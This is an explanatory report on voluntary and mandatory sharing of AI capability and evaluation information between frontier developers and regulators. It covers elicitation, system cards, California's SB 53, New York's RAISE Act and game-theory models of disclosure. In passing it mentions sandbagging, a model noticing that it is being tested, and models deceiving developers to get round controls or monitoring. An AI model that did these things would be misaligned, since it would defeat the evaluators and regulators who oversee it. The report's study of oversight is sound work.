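# Voluntary information-sharing between AI regulators and developers about capabilities and evaluations

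## What developers know that governments do not

In voluntary information-sharing, companies that build advanced AI models tell public officials things about those models that no law requires them to disclose. The most important of these companies are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They can share a test result on an unreleased model, or an engineer's warning that a well-known test no longer works. Officials want this information because they have to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the people who know the model best work for the company that sells it.

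The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, counts the gap between what developers and governments know among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of that to themselves. Policymakers then face an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, but waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. In *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, Computer Weekly reported on a June 2024 open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems and had only weak obligations to share it with governments. California and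 the European Union have since written some reporting duties into law, but these cover what lawmakers thought to ask for, and developers learn a good deal that no outsider would think to ask about.

### What a developer learns, and when

Some of this knowledge exists before the model does. At the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. They undertook to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training", and to share with trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish. The commitments did not spell out which details. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed a list:

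- the expected start and end dates of the training run;
- the expected training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips carry out;
- a description of the training data, for instance how much biological sequence data it contains;
- the capability level the company expects, and whether that comes near any risk threshold;
- how staff will watch for surprises while training is under way;
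- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it;
- how the company protects the cluster and the model from theft and sabotage;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Some items on this list can be used to check others. Researchers have found scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. An official who knows the length of the run, the compute and the size of the dataset can therefore estimate how well the model should perform and compare that with the company's own forecast. If the two agree, both become more credible, and if they don't, the official can ask the company why. The check is weaker than it looks because developers can now improve a model's performance after training by letting it compute for longer on each answer. For the same reason, the *International AI Safety Report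 2026* questions whether training compute will remain a good trigger for regulation.

Belfield thinks the burden on companies would be small, since they already hold everything on the list. The harder objection is commercial, because a rival who learns when a training run ends can guess the release date. He would weigh that risk for each item, publish what is harmless, and give the rest only to trusted actors such as home governments.

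A developer's plan for a model is only a forecast, because scaling laws are inexact. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives the unpredictability of dangerous capabilities as one of its main reasons for oversight. When a model does something unexpected, the training team is the first to find out.

A developer may also use a new model internally well before the public hears of it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects companies' statements about such use. Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that staff who used it were on average about four times as productive. OpenAI disclosed that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex versions. Daily use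 can teach a developer things that a test doesn't, such as how often a person has to step in, or which instructions the model tends to ignore after several hours of work.

### Why a score means little on its own

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including dangerous things. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by the British government's AI Security Institute before it took that name in February 2025, describes the main kinds. The cheapest are automated question sets, which a second model marks against an expert-written rubric. Agent tests give the model software tools and a task, such as breaking into a target computer and finding a hidden string of text. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Automated tests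 take a few days to run and the most thorough work takes several weeks, so a release date can determine how thorough the testing is. The institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

All of these depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. Testers can reword the instructions, adjust the settings that control how varied the answers are, train the model further on similar tasks, or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. They can also build scaffolding, software that gives the model tools and queries it repeatedly.

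The number of attempts a tester allows can have a large effect on a score. For example, if a hypothetical model solves a certain hacking task in one attempt out of five, a tester who allows a single attempt will record a failure 80% of the time. A tester who allows ten independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, will record a success about 89% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An official who reads that a model failed therefore needs to know how many attempts it was allowed.

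*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI models, recorded whether each paper disclosed the conditions of its tests: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding, the use of multiple agents, and prompting strategy. That list omits other details that matter, such as the quality of the prompts. Even the random seed or the maximum answer length can change which of the leading models scores highest. The audit covers academics rather than developers, so it is not evidence that companies hide anything, but it gives a fair idea of how many details a reader needs to interpret a score.

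Evaluations can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model can look safer than it is because of weak elicitation or because of sandbagging, which researchers have observed in experiments and in which a model performs worse under test than elsewhere. Testers can overstate a model's abilities if they tune their methods on the same tasks they use for the final score. The usual remedy is to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

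Giving a government its own access to the model solves only part of this problem. The AI Security Institute's list of what it needed for good testing included a version of the model without safeguards, as well as regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators about elicitation techniques, planned safeguards and the results of internal tests. The institute's staff had a few weeks with each model, which the developer's staff had been working on for much longer.

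### What reaches a system card

The main public source of information about a new model is usually its system card, in which the developer reports the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. System cards generally include headline scores. Developers have also disclosed unwelcome uncertainty. In 2025, several announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and they tightened safeguards as a precaution.

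Companies disclose much less about how they arrived at the scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness. Companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with little on method and too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, and so how many of them its model may already have seen. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Some of that drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies such as xAI, but Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

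The cards and similar publications give broad statements about internal use, like the Mythos Preview one. Charnock and colleagues want more precise answers, such as what share of the changes to a company's training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether models run without human steering for seconds or for days. They accept that some of this information should go only to regulators or trusted evaluators.

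Abandoned tests are harder to trace. A team might drop a test because the marking was faulty, or because the model had found a shortcut that made its score meaningless. Knowing the reason could help a government tester more than another finished result would, since the tester could avoid the same mistake. But a report on a finished product has no obvious place for it, and readers cannot tell what the report omits. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that built a common record for more than 100,000 published results on 5,816 models, lists this among the basic defects of current practice.

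Developers withhold some information to protect trade secrets, but assessors may need that information. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

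All this concerns public information. A government may know much more than the system card contains, if the developer has chosen to share it privately.

### Regulators, testing bodies and consultation

It matters which part of government receives the information. A regulator, such as the EU's AI Office, which acts for the European Commission, is a public body that can impose legal duties or penalties on a developer. A government testing body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), evaluates models but cannot compel anybody. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

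The American testing body, a unit of the Department of Commerce, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it said that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, under agreements with developers. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. Its weakness, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, is that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal obligation to listen to it. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer reports that its work feeds into regulatory regimes, so a developer cannot assume that what it tells the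 testers will never reach regulators.

Legal power alone does not close the information gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that a company uses only in-house. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute, its capabilities and how the company uses it to show that a law applies, but it cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. A released model at least leaves traces that outsiders can study.

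Anderljung and colleagues listed four ways for a regulator to get information about AI development: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits, and protection for whistleblowers. Informal consultation is a conversation meant to help officials learn, with no fixed form and no immediate legal consequence. It is closest to voluntary disclosure, though Anderljung and colleagues had mainly documents in mind. For example, an evaluator at a company might call a counterpart at AISI to say that a new model has begun to detect when it is being tested. For a formal report, by contrast, a rule or binding request determines the content, timing and legal effect.

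In a public consultation, an agency issues a draft rule or a set of questions, and companies, academics and campaigners send in their views. Anderljung and colleagues mention the American version, the Request for Comment, as a way to gather opinion on standards. Officials can learn from a consultation what companies think of a proposed rule, but it is a poor way to find out that a model has just done something alarming.

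### Candour

If an informal exchange has an advantage, it is candour, which means volunteering information that is unfavourable, uncertain or unasked-for. A developer can lack candour without lying. Suppose it correctly tells an official that its model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but does not add that its team spent two days on elicitation, compared with three weeks for the previous model, or that one of its engineers has seen the model do far better in ordinary work. The official would then underestimate what the model can do.

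Omissions like these are hard to catch. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check, but they consider the incentive to mislead weak because a company's written statements can be held against it later. That reasoning applies better to published frameworks and written reports than to undocumented phone calls. A developer can make its claims easier to trust by sharing verifiable information, such as the full log of a test, but that log would not reveal other tests the developer left out.

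Informal consultation is therefore worth a government's time only if officials learn useful things from it that they could not have learned from a system card or their own tests. It must also differ from reporting in more than tone, or a well-drafted reporting rule could do the same job. If it meets both conditions, legislators will want to know whether they can require it. That would be difficult, because being candid largely means telling people things they did not know to ask about.

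## How an informal consultation differs from a formal report

A reporting law has to list in advance what officials want to know. The main American example is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its list is short, so a developer can discover something alarming about a model without being required to report it.

### What developers must report

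SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on the large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. The act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

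- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

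A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

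The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The developer may amend its report if it learns more after filing, but doesn't have to.

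Three of the four kinds of incident require that harm has already occurred, so a worrying test score does not count. The state receives test results in other ways. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card.

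New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same four kinds of incident but allows much less time. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to the bill text (New York State Senate, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives these reports and the quarterly summaries, and must agree to any other schedule for the summaries. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limits are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. In July 2026, Illinois passed a third law that follows the same template but also requires independent audits, according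 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal government once imposed its own reporting duty through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Companies had to report how they trained "dual-use foundation models", who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, whether or not anyone had come to harm. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that the states later adopted, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. But *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain.

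These reports went to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, doubted that the order's legal basis would hold, because it relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

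### The two side by side

| | Formal report | Informal consultation |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | An event, date or release named in the rule | Someone on either side thinks there is something to discuss |
| Who sets the questions | Legislators or an agency, in advance | The people talking, as they go |
| Who speaks | The company, usually after its lawyers have read the text | Often the engineers who ran the tests |
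| Provisional findings | Possible, but risky to put in writing | Normal |
| Record | A dated document that the agency keeps | Notes, if anyone takes them |
| Legal consequence | Penalties for a missing, late or misleading report | None immediately |
| A second question | Only if the rule provides for one | At once |

Some of these differences depend on how the laws are written. In New York, the reporting deadline can start once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the developer may have to report before it has finished investigating. A legislature could also require developers to answer follow-up questions. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't require developers to explain them. New York's office may add reporting requirements by regulation, but that takes far longer than asking a question by phone. In the European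 Union, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with a developer before sending a binding request for information.

The effect of legal consequences is harder to remove by rewording the rules. SB 53 does not say who must write a report, so an engineer could write one, and a lawyer could join an informal call. But a company that can be fined for a misleading statement will want its lawyers to review the report, and they will tend to remove guesses that no rule requires. California exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect an honest guess that turns out to be wrong, but leaving the guess out is still easier than defending it in court.

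Legislators designing a reporting form cannot anticipate everything that officials ought to know. They could add a box for anything else, but they would struggle to punish a company for leaving it empty.

### One result through both channels

In this invented case, a developer has a new model that it has not released but that its staff already use. The developer's evaluators give the model 50 hacking tasks, and it solves 12. After they improve the elicitation by repairing a faulty software tool and allowing more time, it solves 23. In the logs of the 27 failures, they find nine in which the model had found the right approach before time ran out. They suspect that it could solve those too, for a total of 32, but they have not rerun the test. The company's published framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that solves 30 tasks.

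Nothing here is a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone. If the company has assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services within about three months. The act does not specify how detailed the summary must be, so the company might report the score of 23 or only that the model stayed below the company's threshold.

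When the company releases the model, it has to summarise its test results in public. The summary would probably include the score of 23 but omit the earlier 12 as superseded, so readers would not learn that better elicitation had nearly doubled the score. The company could also leave out its suspicion about the other nine tasks, arguing that this is neither an assessment nor a result. It would have a reason to do so, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, and a written admission that the model probably solves 32 tasks would raise the question of why the safeguards were not in place.

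The ban on misleading statements helps a little. The company would find it hard to defend a claim that the model could not reach the threshold if its own evaluators thought the model could. But the company could truthfully say that the model scored below the threshold in its tests, and it is unclear whether a court would find that misleading.

Now suppose one of the evaluators calls a counterpart at a government testing body on the day she reads the logs. She gives him both scores, explains the repaired tool and describes the nine failures. He asks how close the model was to finishing, and she tells him that in six of the nine it had only one step left. He suggests running the tasks again with three times as much time. His team uses a similar time limit, so he also rechecks its results for other companies' models. In an hour he has learned that the published score will probably be too low,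 and that some of his team's scores may be too.

A few months later, the call is less useful. The official's note reads "23/50, maybe low 30s", so the colleague who takes over the file cannot tell which number came from a test. The colleague also cannot compare the model with a rival model whose developer used different tasks. If someone then uses the model in an attack, the company and the official may remember the call differently. The evaluator could have prevented most of these problems by sending the logs after the call, although her employer's lawyers might have wanted to see them first.

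The call also depended on her wanting to make it and on her employer allowing it. If the company had told its staff not to discuss unfinished work, the official would not have known that he was missing anything.

### Proposals between the two

Several researchers have tried to combine the structure of a report with some of the openness of a conversation. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (2023), Mulani and Whittlestone suggested that frontier developers voluntarily send the British government "training run reports". A company would send one before training, more during it, and others before and after release, each more complete than the last. They wanted officials to have at least a month's notice of both training and release. They based the idea on interviews with policy researchers, officials and staff at AI companies.

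Much of the content, such as the compute, the chips and where they are, resembles the list Belfield later drew up. But Mulani and Whittlestone also asked for a full account of the evaluations the company had run, including the size and scope of the effort. In the invented case, officials would then see both scores and probably learn why they differed, but they would hear about the nine suspicious failures only if the company chose to mention them.

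Mulani and Whittlestone did not think access to the model could replace these reports. A company can run tests that a government lacks the staff or expertise to run, some facts cannot be discovered by using a model, and officials would have to wait until training had finished to get access. Mulani and Whittlestone kept the scheme voluntary partly because they thought compulsory or duplicate requests might reduce the amount and quality of the information companies shared. They offered no evidence for this, but the invented case suggests how it could happen.

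Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose who should receive each kind of information. Only governments would get commercially sensitive details, such as a model's architecture and training methods. Other developers and independent experts would also see information on risks, incidents and safeguards, including near misses and failed procedures. A company would have to contribute its own information to receive any from other developers. A rival might learn this way that a short time limit had made a test understate what models could do, and check its own tests for the same fault. In their biosecurity example, developers also report the scaffolding and fine-tuning used in a test, and an official needs such details to interpret a jump from 12 to 23.

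In a voluntary version of the framework, companies might pay a deposit and get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. In a compulsory version, the law would punish negligent or deliberate misreporting but protect companies from liability arising from what they disclosed. Kolt and colleagues warned that a developer obliged to disclose its safety tests may be less willing to run rigorous ones. For example, the easiest way for the invented company to avoid an awkward report would have been to stop testing at 12.

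O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their model from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw tell those who can fix it before they tell the public. A "finder", often the developer, would report a dangerous capability to a "coordinator" in government, who would pass it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that could act on it. In their hypothetical case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the federal cybersecurity agency, which checks the result and takes it to the National Security Council. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch weaknesses, so that when a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve little.

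The proposal estimates that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. It recommends that Congress make reporting compulsory. If Congress does not, companies could sign agreements to share accurate and fully documented information in return for guarantees about how the government would use it.

Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. As a result, some companies would report too much for fear of liability, and others too little for fear that the legal protections wouldn't cover their reports. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted direct contacts to continue, so that a company with an urgent warning about biology could still call someone it knew at the health department.

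One of their safeguards would make the reports less useful. To protect trade secrets, they would have agencies avoid collecting information about how a company achieves a capability, including its fine-tuning techniques. If fine-tuning had helped raise the invented score, the coordinator would receive the score but not learn that fine-tuning had contributed to it.

### Why informal does not mean free to lie

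American law punishes lies to federal officials even when the conversation is voluntary. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, it is a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A false statement is material if it could influence an official decision. It does not have to be in writing or under oath, so the law can apply to a phone call with the federal government's AI testing body. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

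If the invented evaluator told an official there that 12 was the model's best score, she would risk prosecution. She would not risk it by saying she suspected 32, even if she turned out to be wrong, because she believed what she said.

Section 1001 also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts generally require that the person had a legal duty to disclose it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court reversed the concealment convictions of an official who had asked government ethics advisers about a golf trip without telling them everything relevant. The court held that seeking advice voluntarily did not oblige him to disclose everything. A developer that volunteers one test result and withholds another seems to be in a similar position, so the statute gives officials some protection against lies but very little against omissions.

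SB 53 goes further by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even outside the reports that the act requires. A true but incomplete account could be misleading, and the act makes no exception for phone calls. This gives officials more protection, but it also gives a cautious company a reason not to call, because staying silent carries no risk of making a misleading statement.

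### What reports do better

Reports are easier to compare than conversations. California's legislators justified SB 53 partly by arguing that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the state's page for submitting reports, repeats the argument. If every company gives the same kinds of facts about each incident, officials can count incidents and see whether they are becoming more common. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines the incident reports without naming companies. Test scores are harder to compare because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds.

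A legal duty to report also applies to companies that would rather not talk. Officials who rely on phone calls will hear most from the developers that trust them, and they cannot tell whether a quiet company has had no problems or has lawyers who restrict what it shares. Under a reporting duty, a missing report means that nothing reportable happened, that the company missed a reportable event, or that it broke the law.

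Reports also make it easier to hold a company accountable. If the invented model turned out to solve 32 tasks, the published summary would show what the company had claimed and when, and California's attorney general could sue if the claim was misleading. A company that redacts a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the redacted material for five years.

From 2028, large developers covered by the Illinois law will also have to hire an independent auditor every year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that these auditors will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. An auditor could confirm that the invented company had tested its model and published a summary without opening the logs of the nine failures.

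## When a developer has reason to be candid

In the invented case, the evaluator told the official about a suspicion that could have cost her employer money. Economists have long studied when people who know more will share their information with somebody who will act on it, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two approaches. One assumes that the speaker can say anything and that the listener cannot check it. The other assumes that the speaker can prove what she says, so she can withhold information but cannot lie. A call between an evaluator and an official has elements of both, because he cannot check her hunch about the nine failed tasks but can check the log of the test.

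### Talk that officials cannot check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard model of unverifiable talk, or "cheap talk". In an AI version, a developer knows how risky its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the official knows only that every value is equally likely. The official wants an accurate estimate, and his loss is the square of his error. The developer wants his estimate to fall below the true risk by a fixed amount, b, and its loss is the square of the distance from that target. Both sides know b, and the developer can say whatever it likes without penalty.

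If b is 0.1 and the true risk is 0.6, the developer wants the official to believe 0.5, so it would say 0.5 to an official who took its figures literally. An official who expected this would add 0.1 to whatever he heard, and the developer would then say 0.4. The official cannot rely on any precise figure, because the developer always has a reason to understate the risk.

He can sometimes rely on a rougher statement. Suppose that the developer only ever says "low" or "high", and that "low" means a risk below some cut, x. On hearing "low", the official estimates the midpoint of the range from 0 to x, which is x/2. On hearing "high", he estimates (1 + x)/2. The developer will use the words honestly only if, when its risk is exactly x, it doesn't mind which one it says. Its target, x − b, must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

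x − b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = x/2 + ¼

This gives x = ½ + 2b. If b is 0.1, the cut is at 0.7, and the official estimates the risk at 0.35 after hearing "low" and 0.85 after hearing "high". A developer with a risk of 0.65 wants the official to estimate 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it says "low". A developer with a risk of 0.75 wants an estimate of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it says "high".

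The same condition applies to every cut when there are more than two messages. In his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives cuts at ⅓ + 4b and ⅔ + 4b for three messages. If b is 0.1, the upper cut would be above 1, so three messages are impossible. Dean's general formula implies that p messages are possible only if b is less than 1/(2p(p − 1)). Two messages therefore need a b below 0.25, and four need a b below about 0.042.

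| b | Most messages possible | Cuts | Reduction in the official's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.533 and 0.867 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

As the last column shows, having even two words available cuts the official's expected squared error by almost two thirds. He learns less from "low" than from a warning, because "low" covers everything up to 0.7. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, before the developer knows its own model's risk, both sides expect to do better with more messages. A developer therefore has a reason to build a frank relationship with officials before it has results to worry about. But what Dean calls "babbling" is always possible too. In that outcome, the official ignores whatever he hears and the developer has no reason to say anything meaningful.

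The model fits AI badly in one important respect, the developer's motives. In the model, a developer with a risk of 0.9 says "high" because it would rather have the official believe 0.85 than 0.35. A real company might prefer 0.35, and if it always wants the lowest possible estimate, it will say "low" whatever the truth is. It has a reason to avoid a large underestimate only if that would hurt it too, for instance because an unprepared government would blame it after an attack. The model also reduces everything to one number that both sides understand, whereas the official in the invented example did not know that there were nine suspicious failures to ask about.

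In practice, a knowing lie to a federal official can also be a crime, and later work on the model has found that penalties for lying can make talk more informative. Governments' own tests, however, could make developers less forthcoming. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that an expert may reveal less to a decision-maker who has some information of his own. But her model covers a single exchange, so the expert does not have to worry about losing credibility if the decision-maker's information contradicts its claims.

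### Evidence that officials can check

Now suppose the developer can prove its model's risk by handing over a test log, and it wants the official's estimate to be as low as possible. If every company kept quiet, he would estimate 0.5 for each of them. Any company with a risk below 0.5 would do better to show its log. The companies still silent would then have risks between 0.5 and 1, so he would raise his estimate for them to 0.75, and those below 0.75 would show their logs too. His estimate for the rest would keep rising, first to 0.875, until only a company with the worst possible result had nothing to gain from disclosure.

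Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman developed it in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). If it held for AI, officials would hardly need a reporting law, because they could treat a developer's silence as bad news.

The argument fails if a silent company may have nothing to show, as Dye (1985) explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. Suppose that three of twelve companies have not run the test and that the official cannot tell which. The average risk of these three is 0.5. The other nine have results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the three with risks above ⅔, which average ⅚, keep quiet. The official estimates the risk of each of the six silent companies at ⅔, the average for the group. None of the three hiding a result would gain by proving that its risk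 is higher.

More generally, if a share u of companies have no result, unravelling stops at 1/(1 + √u). Even if only 1% of companies have not run the test, it stops at about 0.91, so the worst 9% of results, which a government most needs to see, stay hidden.

Officials cannot easily punish this kind of silence. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how regulators get information from the companies they regulate, points out that a company may have disclosed nothing because it had nothing to disclose. A regulator who penalises such a company will look unfair.

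Unravelling probably works best for well-known tests. Officials can be fairly sure that a frontier developer has run them, and would notice if a familiar score were missing from a system card. They can't assume that the developer did extra runs with a repaired tool, or that its evaluators noticed something in the logs. Logs may also contain trade secrets, such as how the company got better performance out of the model, so a company might withhold good results too, which makes its silence harder to interpret.

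If disclosure hurts a developer in this way, asking more companies may not help. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* finds that, under some conditions, each informant discloses less when the others disclose more, and the person asking can end up worse off with more informants. If concealing or falsifying information is what hurts them, each informant instead discloses more when the others do. This applies to information that several developers have, such as a fault in a widely used test, but not to one company's result on its own model.

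### Choosing not to find out

A legislature could require companies to hand over any test results they have. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) showed how such a duty can backfire even if testing is free. Suppose the government demands expensive safeguards whenever an official's estimate of a model's risk is above 0.6. Without the duty, the official knows that any company could have run the test, so he suspects a silent one of hiding a bad result. To clear itself, the company has to test its model and show him the log.

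If companies obey a duty to report their results, silence means that a company has not run the test. The official's estimate for that company is then the average, 0.5, and the company avoids the safeguards. Running the test would give it a 40% chance of getting a result above 0.6 and having to report it, so the company is better off not testing.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, considered tests that cost money. Sellers who can withhold bad results gain more from testing than sellers who must disclose them, so a duty to disclose reduces testing in his model as well. He did not see this as a reason to spare sellers the duty, because without it they have an incentive to spend more on testing than is socially worthwhile. But his analysis concerned sellers and buyers, and if an AI model helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will be neither.

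A company that only has to talk to regulators may also avoid learning details. According to *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), a sender that can save money by investigating less closely will pass on everything it knows, since it has no reason to pay for details it would hold back. Such a company would be completely open with an official, who might still learn very little.

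Mulani and Whittlestone had the same worry about their British scheme, and suggested assurances about how officials could use the information, and possibly protection from liability. It is hard to know how often AI companies avoid tests for this reason, because there are no records of tests that were never run.

Developers also have commercial reasons to test. Customers will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, so a company will want to measure a model's hacking ability whatever the reporting rules are. A study of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen has much less commercial value and takes longer. The disincentive to test is therefore likely to be strongest for biological and chemical weapons, where not knowing what a model can do could be especially dangerous.

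A law could require the tests themselves, but it would be hard to specify how much effort a company must put into elicitation. A weak test that finds nothing protects the company about as well as no test. Companies may also disobey a duty to disclose. American law requires chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day when Coglianese and colleagues were writing. When the agency offered an amnesty, companies submitted 11,000 old studies they had not disclosed. Some said the rules had been unclear.

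### Dealing with the same officials again

The models so far cover a single exchange, but a frontier developer will deal with the same government again over its next AI model. Coglianese and colleagues argue that a company gains credibility by volunteering information against its own interest, at least occasionally. Officials are then more likely to believe it when it makes a convenient claim, such as that a proposed safeguard would cost too much. If they catch it in a deception, they can make its dealings with them harder for years.

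The strength of this incentive depends on how likely officials are to discover a hidden result. Suppose a company would save $10 million by hiding a result and lose $40 million if officials stopped trusting it. Hiding the result pays as long as the chance of discovery is below one in four. That chance may be high for a public model, but for one the company uses only internally, officials depend more on employees willing to talk.

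Coglianese and colleagues had heavily regulated industries in mind, where civil servants tend to stay in their posts for a long time. AI developers have less reason to expect to deal with the same officials for years. CNA reported, for example, that some officials of the American testing body are moving to the White House. A company that believes its next model will decide whether it beats its rivals may also care little about what officials think of it in three years.

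Employees who talk to regulators have their own reputations to consider. Coglianese and colleagues note that employees sometimes cooperate with a regulator to make their later dealings with the agency easier, even if their employer gains nothing. The hypothetical evaluator might want the official to take her calls in future, or she might care whether the official's tests work. But employees who disclose something damaging to their employer can lose their jobs and struggle to find another in the industry.

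### Rivals and the threat of regulation

A regulator can use what it learns from one company to make rules for all of them, so companies share an interest in keeping quiet. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with two companies, A and B, that each decide whether to disclose information. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | Both gain from silence (A, B) | B gains if it alone discloses (A, B) |
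|---|---|---|
| Neither discloses | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A discloses | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B discloses | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both disclose | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When both companies gain from silence, neither has a reason to break it alone. But their silence depends on trust. With these payoffs, a company does better to disclose if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that its rival will disclose. In the right-hand column, B does better by disclosing whatever A does, perhaps because new rules would hurt A more. A can see this, so it discloses too and gets 4 instead of the 0 it would get by staying silent.

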